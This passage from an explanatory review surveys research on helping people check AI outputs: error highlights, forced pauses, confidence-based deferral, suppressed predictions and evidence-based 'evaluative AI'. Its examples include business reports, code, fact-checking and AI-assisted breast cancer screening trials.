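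Zhang and colleagues suggest that highlights help people catch an error only if they already have a good idea of the answer. Someone who is sure that a biography describes a teacher can see that the AI relied on the wrong words, but someone torn between surgeon and professor will see highlighted words that fit the AI's answer and have nothing to compare them with. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. They had expected highlights to make no difference on easy decisions.

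In the maze experiments, by contrast, a drawn path reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes. The two results are compatible because the tasks were hard in different ways. A large maze takes longer to solve, but it has one clear answer, which the path reveals. Hard biographies take no longer to read than easy ones. They are hard because more than one answer seems plausible, and the highlights don't show which is true. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer.

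The limit applies to links and intermediate steps too. A link to the income statement helps an analyst who knows that the bank wants the group's revenue, but one who doesn't know this can open the link, find the same number, and accept the wrong value. Participants in the greenhouse gas experiment could also see the evidence, but missed most of the values that broke an accounting rule. Zhang and colleagues warn against generalizing from a single task and one style of explanation. For difficult decisions, they favour evidence that experts already use, such as references to medical literature, or systems that help people compare hypotheses without recommending an answer.

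### Does easier checking save work or move it?

The main objection to all these designs is that evidence takes time to read. Whether they save time overall depends on what people did before. In the worked example, links and correctable fields save 23.5 minutes for an analyst who used to redo everything, but add 6.5 minutes for one who used to accept everything unread.

Most of the experiments fit this pattern. Karagiannis et al. compared their system with manual work and found a large time saving. Kazemitabaar et al. and Ferdowsi et al. compared theirs with simpler AI tools and found no significant time saving. MUSE did save time compared with other tools, but the study was small. A company that judges evidence displays by speed alone might therefore drop them where staff had been accepting results without checking, even though the displays could prevent the most errors there.

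More evidence may also just make people trust an answer more, whether or not it is right. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people four tools for checking the numbers in a news article: an automatic verdict, a chatbot, a table of the data and a chart builder. Some started with the AI and confirmed its answers by hand, others did the reverse, and a third group used both side by side. Participants relied mainly on charts to check the AI's conclusions, and trusted the AI more when several tools agreed. But tools that use the same dataset will give the same wrong answer if the dataset is wrong. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues ask whether such combinations improve people's judgement or "merely shift reliance patterns". *VArify* cites a study in which even experts trusted wrong answers too much when a helpful-looking diagram came with them.

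People under time pressure may not look at the evidence at all. Hugie and colleagues cite research by Lebovitz and colleagues on radiologists in three hospital departments who received AI recommendations without explanations. Radiologists in one department investigated the recommendations and used them in their diagnoses, while those in the other two did neither. Investigating took considerable effort and the radiologists were already overworked, which may be why those in the other two departments ignored the AI. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Kazemitabaar and colleagues could have detected this kind of underreliance, because the AI was wrong in every case they analysed.

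## Can highlights and forced pauses direct checking to the right places?

Designers have tried two ways to get people to look at the evidence. Highlights mark the parts of a result that are most likely to be wrong, which makes errors easier to find because users have fewer places to search. Forced pauses make it harder to accept a result without thinking, for example by withholding the AI's answer until users have given their own.

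Highlights only work if the software can locate the errors. Forced pauses don't require this, but they slow users down on correct results as well as wrong ones.

### Highlights in a business report

Chakraborty, Connolly and colleagues tested highlights at the consulting firm Accenture (*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024). Business researchers there had 70 hours to write executive summaries of two company profiles. They received a ChatGPT draft for each and could use as much of it as they liked.

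One group saw the plain drafts. A second group saw possibly false statements marked in orange and, below each draft, a blue list of things the prompt mentioned but the draft left out. A third group saw these marks plus purple ones on passages that were probably right because they matched the prompt and reference sources.

| | No highlights | Likely errors and omissions | Likely errors, omissions and correct passages |
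|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time compared with no highlights | – | Not significant | 43% in the first task, 61% in the second |

Highlights reduced the number of missed errors by about 24% in the first task and 9% in the second. The effect on omissions was much larger, but people who had the blue list still detected only about half of them. Some may have read the list and decided that the missing item didn't matter.

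The researchers describe the highlights as "friction", meant to slow people down and make them think, but their results suggest that the marks worked mainly by showing people where to look. The purple marks slowed people down considerably, yet the group that saw them detected no more omissions than the group that didn't. The article doesn't say how many people took part, so it's hard to say how much extra time a "not significant" difference could represent. The researchers produced the highlights partly by hand, and a fully automatic tool would probably be less accurate.

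### Which words should a tool mark?

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each one. The easiest way to highlight doubtful passages is to mark low-probability tokens. But when dozens of names would suit a new variable, the model gives each of them a low probability although none is wrong. The model can also give a high probability to a mistake.

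Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared this method with marking the tokens that programmers are likely to change. To find these tokens, they had other programmers correct the same AI-written code and marked every token that at least four out of six changed. Both methods marked about the same amount of code. Thirty programmers then had ten minutes to correct each of three faulty programs, one with each kind of highlight and one with none.

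| | No highlights | Improbable tokens marked | Likely edits marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests that the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Marked tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Unmarked tokens left unchanged | 79% | 81% | 87% |

The programmers were significantly faster with likely edits marked than with improbable tokens marked. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference fell just short of significance, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably reduced the measured benefit, since 70% ran out of time without highlights but only 44% did with likely edits marked.

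Marks on improbable tokens often fell on correct code, and one programmer said, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it." But marking tokens that were likely to be edited lowered the share of them that programmers left unchanged from 54% to 35%.

The published averages give no sign that highlights made programmers edit the unmarked code less. In the last row of the table, programmers with highlights left 87% of the unmarked code unchanged, compared with 79% for programmers without highlights, but the 79% covers all the code, including the tokens most in need of correction. Without those tokens, the averages imply that programmers left about 87% of the code unchanged in both cases. This calculation is rough because the mix of tasks differed slightly.

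The experiment was also a best case, because the marks came from people who had already corrected the same programs. A commercial tool would have to learn from records of what programmers changed in other code. As Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, such records omit mistakes that people never notice, so the tool would leave those mistakes unmarked.

### What happens to the errors without a mark?

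Suppose that a result has 100 parts and 10 are wrong. The tool highlights 10 parts, and 7 of those are wrong. A user who checks only the highlighted parts leaves 3 errors behind. If each check takes 2.5 minutes, as in the earlier worked example, the costs are as follows (without the time to correct the errors):

| What the user checks | Time | Errors found | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
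| All 100 parts | 250 min | 10 | 25 min |
| The 10 highlighted parts | 25 min | 7 | 3.6 min |
| The other 90 parts | 225 min | 3 | 75 min |

Suppose that each uncaught error causes 50 minutes of trouble. Without highlights, the user does best to check everything, and no errors remain. With highlights, checking the other 90 parts would take 225 minutes and prevent only 150 minutes of trouble, so the same user does best to stop after the highlighted parts. This saves the user time but lets through three errors that they would have caught without highlights. For a user who previously accepted everything unread, the same highlights reduce errors from ten to three.

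Highlights can therefore lead to more errors even if everyone responds to them sensibly. The verification cliff also remains for the unmarked parts, where checking is still slow and is now even less likely to find an error. If links to the evidence cut each check to half a minute, checking the other 90 parts would take 45 minutes and become worthwhile again.

Automatic checkers do miss this many errors or more. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested one on 90 mistakes planted in AI research papers, and it found 60% of them. In a separate test, human reviewers confirmed 263 of its 316 warnings (83%). Users could easily overestimate such a tool, because they see its few false alarms but not the errors it misses.

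For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, though, and someone who combines several checkers has to deal with the false alarms from each.

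Highlights are particularly bad at showing omissions, because there is no text to mark. One of the programs in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues had to write numbers in base 7. The AI's code added an unnecessary zero, which the likely-edit highlights marked, but it also lacked a special case, which they couldn't mark. Three of the nine programmers with these highlights submitted code that passed the tests but lacked the case, as did three of the ten who had improbable tokens marked and two of the eleven without highlights, so the highlights may not have caused the mistake. Those with likely edits marked did submit this code sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 minutes for those with improbable tokens marked and 7.5 for those without highlights.

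Several participants said they assumed unmarked code was correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that highlights may only shift automation bias, so that people trust the highlights too much instead of the code. They suggest adding margin notes where something may be missing. The blue list at Accenture did something similar, but this was possible only because the prompt specified what the text should contain.

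There is little direct evidence on how often people find an unmarked error when the tool has marked other parts of the same result. Chakraborty and colleagues planted unmarked errors in their drafts, but they don't report separately how many of these each group found. *QE4PE* (2025) studied people correcting machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch, with serious errors planted in the text. Most of the highlighting methods marked more than 62% of the planted errors, and people corrected 16–20% more of the planted errors with highlights than without. Despite this overall gain, people may have missed some unmarked errors that they would have caught without highlights.

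### A panel that opens only when a check fails

A tool can also direct attention by appearing only when something looks wrong. In *DIASENTINEL*, Shueh, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, which they built for a hospital in Taiwan. It estimates a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year and writes a report with recommendations for the doctor.

Before the doctor sees the report, four sets of fixed rules compare it with the patient's risk score, laboratory values and trends, and with the guideline passages the system retrieved. A language model also judges whether those passages support the recommendations. If all checks pass, the results stay in a closed panel with a heading such as "Verified". If any check fails, the panel opens and shows the report's statement next to what the data support. In a demonstration, the researchers altered a report to say a patient's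 blood sugar was rising, although the records showed it was stable. The panel opened and showed the discrepancy, with buttons to accept or override the finding.

The closed panel spares the doctor from reading about a dozen passed checks per report, but a doctor could easily conclude too much from it. The fixed rules caught all 12 errors the researchers planted and raised no false alarms on 12 clean cases, but rules that catch only 80% of errors would still catch 12 out of 12 about 7% of the time. The language model missed 4 of 20 unsupported claims. In three of these cases it answered "uncertain", which the system counts as a pass, so the panel can stay closed when a check's result is in doubt. If one recommendation in ten were unsupported and the model missed one in five of those, about one in 46 of the recommendations that passed would be unsupported.

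A passed check also means only that the report agrees with the data and guidelines behind it, including the risk score. When the researchers set the threshold for "high risk", 28% of the patients who went on to develop diabetes within the year scored below it. A report that correctly repeats a misleadingly low score passes every check, so "Verified" does not mean that the patient is at low risk.

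Shueh and colleagues tested the checks only on cases they made up and not with doctors, so nobody knows how doctors interpret a closed panel. The panel would be less misleading if it opened when a check was uncertain and if its heading showed what the checks cover, such as "report matches records, risk score not checked". The system already shows the patient's original records below the panel, so a doctor can look up a laboratory value without relying on the checks.

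### Making people think before they accept

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds of forced pause with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

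Some participants worked without the AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation, in one version with a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs gave the same explanation but made people do something first:

- click a button to see the suggestion,
- make their own decision, which they could then change,
- wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

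The results for picking the ingredient were as follows:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced pauses reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had never seen its suggestion. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

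Across all meals, pauses brought no significant gain. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate suggestions but only 67% with a pause. This difference may be due to chance. If it is real, the pauses made people reject some good suggestions as well as bad ones. In that case, pauses would improve accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With a tool that is wrong one time in twenty, like the one at the bank, they would lower accuracy by about four percentage points.

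Users also rated the systems with forced pauses as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the systems they liked and trusted least. Average ratings of trust and of willingness to use the system were slightly but not significantly lower with pauses. The dislike was clearer among people who enjoy demanding mental work, as measured by a short questionnaire. In this group, forced pauses raised the share of fully correct answers (ingredient and replacement) from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. The rise in the other half of the participants, from 3% to 6%, could be chance. A company that chooses its interface by user ratings could therefore remove the pauses because of complaints from the people the pauses help most.

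### Why would a pause help?

In their paper on the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing can be seen as a change in the cost of effort. If users weigh effort against loss, a 30-second wait matters because they have to wait anyway, so thinking takes no extra time. For users who accept out of habit, the interruption itself may be enough to make them think. The meal experiment fits both explanations.

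The pause also has to be long enough to be useful. Thirty seconds is enough time to look at a photograph of a meal and guess which ingredient has the most carbohydrates, but not to find ten values in an annual report. If analysts had to decide before seeing the AI's result, they would have to extract the values by hand every time, which would defeat the purpose of the tool. The designs that worked for meals are therefore hard to apply to finished work, where the verification cliff is highest.

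A reflection exercise may also seem to work without improving decisions. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomly assigned physicians to diagnose a simulated case with or without an exercise meant to counter bias. The exercise didn't improve their accuracy, but the physicians who used it believed it was effective. No AI was involved, so the study didn't test whether the exercise helps physicians reject an AI's wrong suggestions.

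Another approach is to leave out part of the explanation so that the user has to complete it. De Jong and colleagues tested this in two studies (*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 2025). In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions.

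Showing the whole path did help in the maze experiments, but few full explanations expose errors as clearly as that path did. The tasks used to test partial explanations also suited them, because participants could fill in much of what was missing in seconds by adding up a few lengths or rereading a sentence. For the analyst, a partial explanation could open the right page of the annual report without marking the line. If it opened only the report, the analyst would have to search by hand again.

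It is also unclear how long such effects last, because researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing within single sessions (De Jong, 2026, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*). A pause that makes someone think on the first day may be a nuisance they click through by the hundredth, as drug alerts are for many prescribers.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forced pauses only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. This would save time and might keep people from getting used to the pauses. At the bank, the tool could ask the analyst to look up only the two least certain values before it shows its own figures, which would take about 6 minutes instead of 30. But the software would again have to predict where its errors are, and a wrong value among the other eight would reach the analyst without a pause or a mark.

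## Should some results skip human review altogether?

The bank could also use deferral, where the analyst would review only the values the tool is unsure about and the rest would go into the records unread. With highlights, by contrast, someone still approves the whole result.

Deferral doesn't make any single check easier. It reduces the number of cases in which a person faces the verification cliff.

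### Where should the threshold be?

The simplest rule compares the system's confidence s, its estimated probability that a result is right, with a threshold τ:

accept if s ≥ τ, defer if s < τ.

The rule needs calibrated confidence, which means that about 95% of the results with a confidence of 0.95 are right.

The best threshold depends on the cost of a check and the cost of an error. Suppose a check takes c minutes and catches a share d of errors, and each uncaught error causes L minutes of trouble. By the earlier rule for when a check pays, (1 − s) × d × L must be more than c, so the threshold is

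τ = 1 − c / (d × L).

If a check takes 2.5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, the threshold τ is about 0.95 when an error wastes one hour and 0.995 when it wastes ten. If a link to the source cuts the check to half a minute, the threshold for one-hour errors rises to 0.99. People should review more cases when checks take less time.

In an invented example, the bank's tool extracts 10,000 values a month and gets 500 wrong. It assigns high confidence to 8,000 values, of which 80 are wrong (1%), and defers the other 2,000, of which 420 are wrong (21%). Reviewers take 2.5 minutes per value and catch 80% of errors. They may also change a correct value to a wrong one.

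| What people check | Time | Errors left if reviewers spoil no right values | Errors left if they spoil 1% of right values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 hours | 500 | 500 |
| The 2,000 deferred values | 83 hours | 164 | 180 |
| All 10,000 values | 417 hours | 100 | 195 |

Reviewers find an error about every 15 minutes among the deferred values, but take more than five hours to find each one among the confident values. If they wrongly change 1% of the correct values, reviewing the confident ones introduces 79 errors and corrects only 64.

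How well this works depends on whether low confidence picks out the errors. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter rule on a model that sorted 5,000 medical notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories, such as "spinal" or "hip". The system deferred a note if its confidence was low, if the text did not support the category, or if the language made a mistake more likely. It accepted 72.3% of the notes and got 84.4% of those right, compared with 71.5% across all the notes.

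These figures imply that about 62% of the deferred notes were wrong, so the rule mostly selected notes that needed correction. Deferring them removed about 60% of the errors that would otherwise have been accepted, but nearly one in six accepted notes was still wrong. Ali and colleagues ran the test on old records, without clinicians, so it doesn't show how many of the deferred errors a person would have corrected.

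### What do people add to an AI's prediction?

The bank example assumes that people catch errors and change correct values to wrong ones at fixed rates. In reality, both rates depend on what the AI tells them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) presents a way to measure this effect and work out which cases to automate.

Their task was to classify statements as true or false. The AI gives a calibrated probability x that a statement is true, and V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. Without a person, the AI picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The rule is then:

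automate if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x), otherwise ask a person.

Agarwal and colleagues call V a "sufficient statistic" because a designer who knows V doesn't need to know anything else about how people think or how hard they try. Researchers can measure V once and use it to predict the accuracy of many mixes of automation and advice. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on x, not on how the AI words its advice or what evidence it used.

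A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. Skipping human review therefore improves accuracy only if people do a bad job of combining the AI's prediction with their own judgement.

In July 2024, 1,501 people recruited online each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, but they could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and accurate probability estimates raised their chance of winning another $20.

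Participants got 73.5% of statements right, almost the same as the 73.3% that the AI would have scored alone. But they did much better than the AI when its confidence was low and worse when it was high. When the AI gave a statement a 50% probability of being true, they were right 62% of the time. When it gave 24%, they were right about 73% of the time, although always answering "false" would have been right 76% of the time. The AI alone was more accurate whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

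The main cause was overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weigh the AI's prediction correctly would add only 0.1. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided, but this reduced accuracy only slightly. Professionals may differ, since an earlier study found that radiologists judged their own abilities well but gave the AI too little weight.

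In September 2024, the researchers tested five arrangements with 2,000 new participants:

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 s |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 s |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels (likely false, uncertain, likely true) | 72.5% | 45 s |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% | 16 s |
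| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 s |

(The times are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided.)

The method recommends the last arrangement, but its advantage over the one above it could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases, and showing people an uncertain prediction added little. If people must make every decision, for example because the law requires it, they should see the AI's prediction. Showing it as one of three levels works as well as showing an exact probability.

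People raised accuracy by only 1.6 points over full automation and spent 20 seconds per statement, or about 21 minutes for each additional correct answer. That much time may be worthwhile for a medical diagnosis but not for a trivia question.

The August 2026 version also estimates results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, with web search. Sol alone gets 86.4% of the statements right. The best arrangement would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw Sol's predictions and decided everything themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates are based on the 2024 data and assume that people respond to Sol as they did to GPT-4o. Sol's real accuracy is probably higher, because when the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors, 12 of the statements had wrong or ambiguous labels.

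The assumption behind the method held up fairly well. The method's predictions for the five arrangements were within 1.6 points of the results, although people without AI did somewhat better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also easier for people. The assumption is more likely to fail where people and the AI rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, models people who treat the AI's advice as independent confirmation and so count shared evidence twice. For example, if a doctor and an AI both base their diagnosis on the same blood test, their agreement is weaker evidence than the doctor thinks. Under this model, when the overlap is large, the person should decide alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide once it is strong. There is no stage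 in between where the AI should advise the person.

### One reader, two readers or none in breast screening

Breast screening provides the best evidence from real use. In many programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, although radiologists are in short supply and well over 99% of the women screened have no cancer.

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas in the images and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Every examination still had at least one human reader, so the trial did not test skipping human review altogether.

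The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44.2% less reading. False alarms did not rise significantly.

Finding more cancers at screening could simply mean finding harmless ones. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which come to light between screenings after a scan that seemed normal. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, published this main result of the trial:

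| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% drop in interval cancers could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more). But the trial was designed to show only that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it met that goal. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. The AI both reduced the number of readers and marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't show how each change would have worked alone. The marks may have helped readers find enough extra cancers to make up for any missed without a second reader.

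### An alert after the radiologist has decided

The German PRAIM study covered more women but did not assign them at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 461,818 women, screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists. Two radiologists read every scan. If either found it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

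The AI tagged 56.7% of scans as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% of scans it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read these scans without being told that the AI had flagged them. An alert showing the suspicious area appeared only if the radiologist judged the scan normal, and they could then change their decision or reject the alert. The AI did not label the remaining scans.

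The safety net is a form of cognitive forcing, but it interrupts radiologists only when they disagree with a confident AI. In the group with AI support, it triggered alerts on 2,233 of 260,739 scans, or fewer than one in a hundred. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of those women had breast cancer. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, a far better yield than that of the drug alerts doctors have learned to ignore. It will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also cancers.

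After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, and called back about the same number of women. The unadjusted cancer rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment was needed because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software. Some read the "normal" scans with it and then switched to their old software for the others, partly because the old software had better tools for examining suspicious areas. As a result, the scans read without AI contained more cancers than they otherwise would have. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. The result held up in many checks, but the randomized Swedish trial is stronger evidence.

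Much of the increase also came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some cases never would. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 such cases per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it, so some women may have received treatment they didn't need.

PRAIM also shows how many cancers radiologists find by reading scans that the AI classified as normal. In the AI-supported group, radiologists called back 1,905 women from 154,891 such scans, and 20 had cancer. That is about 95 women called back for each cancer, compared with about 7 across all scans in the group. With two readers per scan and an average reading time of 39 seconds, radiologists spent roughly 170 hours reading these scans for each cancer found.

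Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" scans. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read. They would have called back 15% fewer women and found 16.7% more cancers than without AI, almost the same gain in cancers found as with full review. But radiologists did read those scans, so the calculation doesn't show how they would behave if they saw only the other scans, where cancer is more common. It also leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

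### Hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong

A system can also withhold uncertain predictions, so that the person decides without them. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*, using emergency department records from two US hospitals. One AI model predicted which arriving patients would die or need intensive care, and another predicted which patients would return within 30 days of going home. An auditor model hid the predictions it estimated were likely to be wrong or uncertain.

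The researchers took clinicians' original decisions from the records and used fixed rules to simulate how they would respond to the AI. The simulated clinicians always accepted a prediction for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or came with a severe complaint. For other patients, they accepted it 20% of the time. They changed their decision only if the AI rated the patient at higher risk than they had.

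The table shows how well each arrangement separated patients who had the bad outcome from those who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Task and hospital | Clinicians alone | AI alone | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773 to 0.784 |
| Arrival, Beth Israel | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806 to 0.811 |
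| Going home, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905 to 0.914 |
| Going home, Beth Israel | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885 to 0.917 |

(The last column gives the range for three versions of the auditor.)

Hiding predictions helped when the AI was worse than the clinicians and hurt when it was better. At Beth Israel, even with the best auditor, the simulated clinicians did worse on the second task than they would have without the AI. When the researchers substituted an artificial model that was right 95% of the time, one auditor reduced the score for arriving patients at Vanderbilt from 0.941 to 0.772, the same score the clinicians had achieved alone.

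The results depend heavily on the rules for the simulated clinicians, who accept many predictions without judging whether they are right. Real clinicians might also learn to draw conclusions when the AI shows no prediction. Brown and colleagues warn that people who know that the system hides doubtful predictions may trust the remaining ones too much. If the patient population then changes and nobody updates the auditor, it could let wrong predictions through to clinicians who have stopped questioning them.

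### What happens to the cases that nobody reads?

The case for full automation is strongest where the AI makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers. Clinicians diagnosing eardrum images overruled far more correct diagnoses than incorrect ones, and participants in the fact-checking experiment did worse than the AI on the statements it was confident about. Review may also be mostly a formality. In PRAIM, radiologists spent 16 seconds or less on half of the "normal" scans. If analysts would accept the confident values without reading them anyway, deferral at least frees their time for the doubtful ones.

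However, whether an AI is better than people can depend on the test. *ESR Essentials*, which gives recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, notes that AI beat radiologists in reading experiments but only matched their original readings of consecutive women in real screening programmes. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists. But according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists still read the scans in that study and those the AI flagged went to a conference, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

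Deferral also can't catch errors that the system makes with confidence. In the bank example, 80 of the 164 remaining errors are in values that nobody checked. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that a newer version of one model gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had detected at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. But it gave that score to only 44.5% of interval cancers, no better than before. Under the Swedish trial's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader. Some interval cancers are not yet visible at screening, so a low score isn't always a mistake.

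The threshold may also stop working when the cases change. Suppose companies adopt a new reporting format and the tool's error rate on confident values rises from 1% to 4%. Unread errors go from 80 to 320 a month, and the tool's confidence doesn't reflect the increase. Under full review, analysts would soon notice the extra errors.

A small random audit can reveal such a shift. If the bank carefully checks 160 of the 8,000 confident values each month, which takes less than seven hours, it should find one or two errors in a normal month and six or seven after the change. An alarm set at five errors would go off by mistake in about 2% of normal months and would detect the change within the first month about three times in four. The sample has to be random because complaints and corrections reveal only the errors that someone notices. Audits are harder in breast screening, where it can take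 years to find out that a "normal" scan was wrong.

Someone also has to answer for the errors that get through. An analyst can't reasonably take the blame for a value they never saw, and making them sign for it would recreate the double bind Woods described, in which a person has responsibility but no real authority. It makes more sense to hold the person who sets the threshold responsible, provided they see the audit results and can lower the share of cases that skip review. For breast screening, Eisemann and colleagues want the risks and legal consequences assessed first, and then guidelines that define when AI-supported reading may replace two human readers.

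## Should the system give a verdict at all?

Most of the designs so far start with the AI's answer and change how people check it or which cases they check. Some researchers believe that the answer itself causes the problem. If a tool recommends nothing, its users have no recommendation to accept without reading and must reach their own conclusion. Woods made the same case in 1985.

A system can be useful without giving a verdict. It can set out the evidence on each option, point out problems before the person decides, present objections to a decision the person has already made, or narrow the options to a short list.

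### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares AI tools to two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you the right answer and why it is right, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are planning to do, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you mention, but never offers an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. (People with a queue of cases waiting might choose differently.)

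Miller argues that nearly all AI decision support works like Bluster, and that this has two bad effects. People fixate on the recommended option, and the explanation makes this worse because it defends that option and rarely includes evidence against it. People also lose control over which options they get help with. A doctor who suspects a diagnosis other than the AI's can at most ask why the AI ruled it out.

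Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", is based on research showing that experts quickly form a few hypotheses and then look for evidence that would confirm or refute each one. In a study he cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

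In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system highlights the three most likely without ranking them. The doctor clicks on basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itching and recent colour change count against it. The doctor can then view the evidence for and against melanoma before deciding. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

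At the bank, such a tool could show two candidate revenue figures, the group's and the division's, each with its line in the annual report. An analyst who knows which one the bank wants could choose in seconds.

This design removes the "accept" button, but the user still has to weigh the evidence. A user who wants to avoid that effort can pick whichever option has the most evidence in its favour, and the display then works much like a recommendation. Miller sees a real risk that people will ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and he doubts that his approach will reduce mental effort. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when there is time to explore the options.

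### A test with house prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age, location and quality of construction. The system measured how strongly each feature supported each price with the formula

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | price) / P(feature | any other price)].

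If 60% of low-priced houses are old, but only 20% of the others are, then being old gives a house a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of "low". A negative weight counts against a price, and a weight of zero means the feature doesn't help decide.

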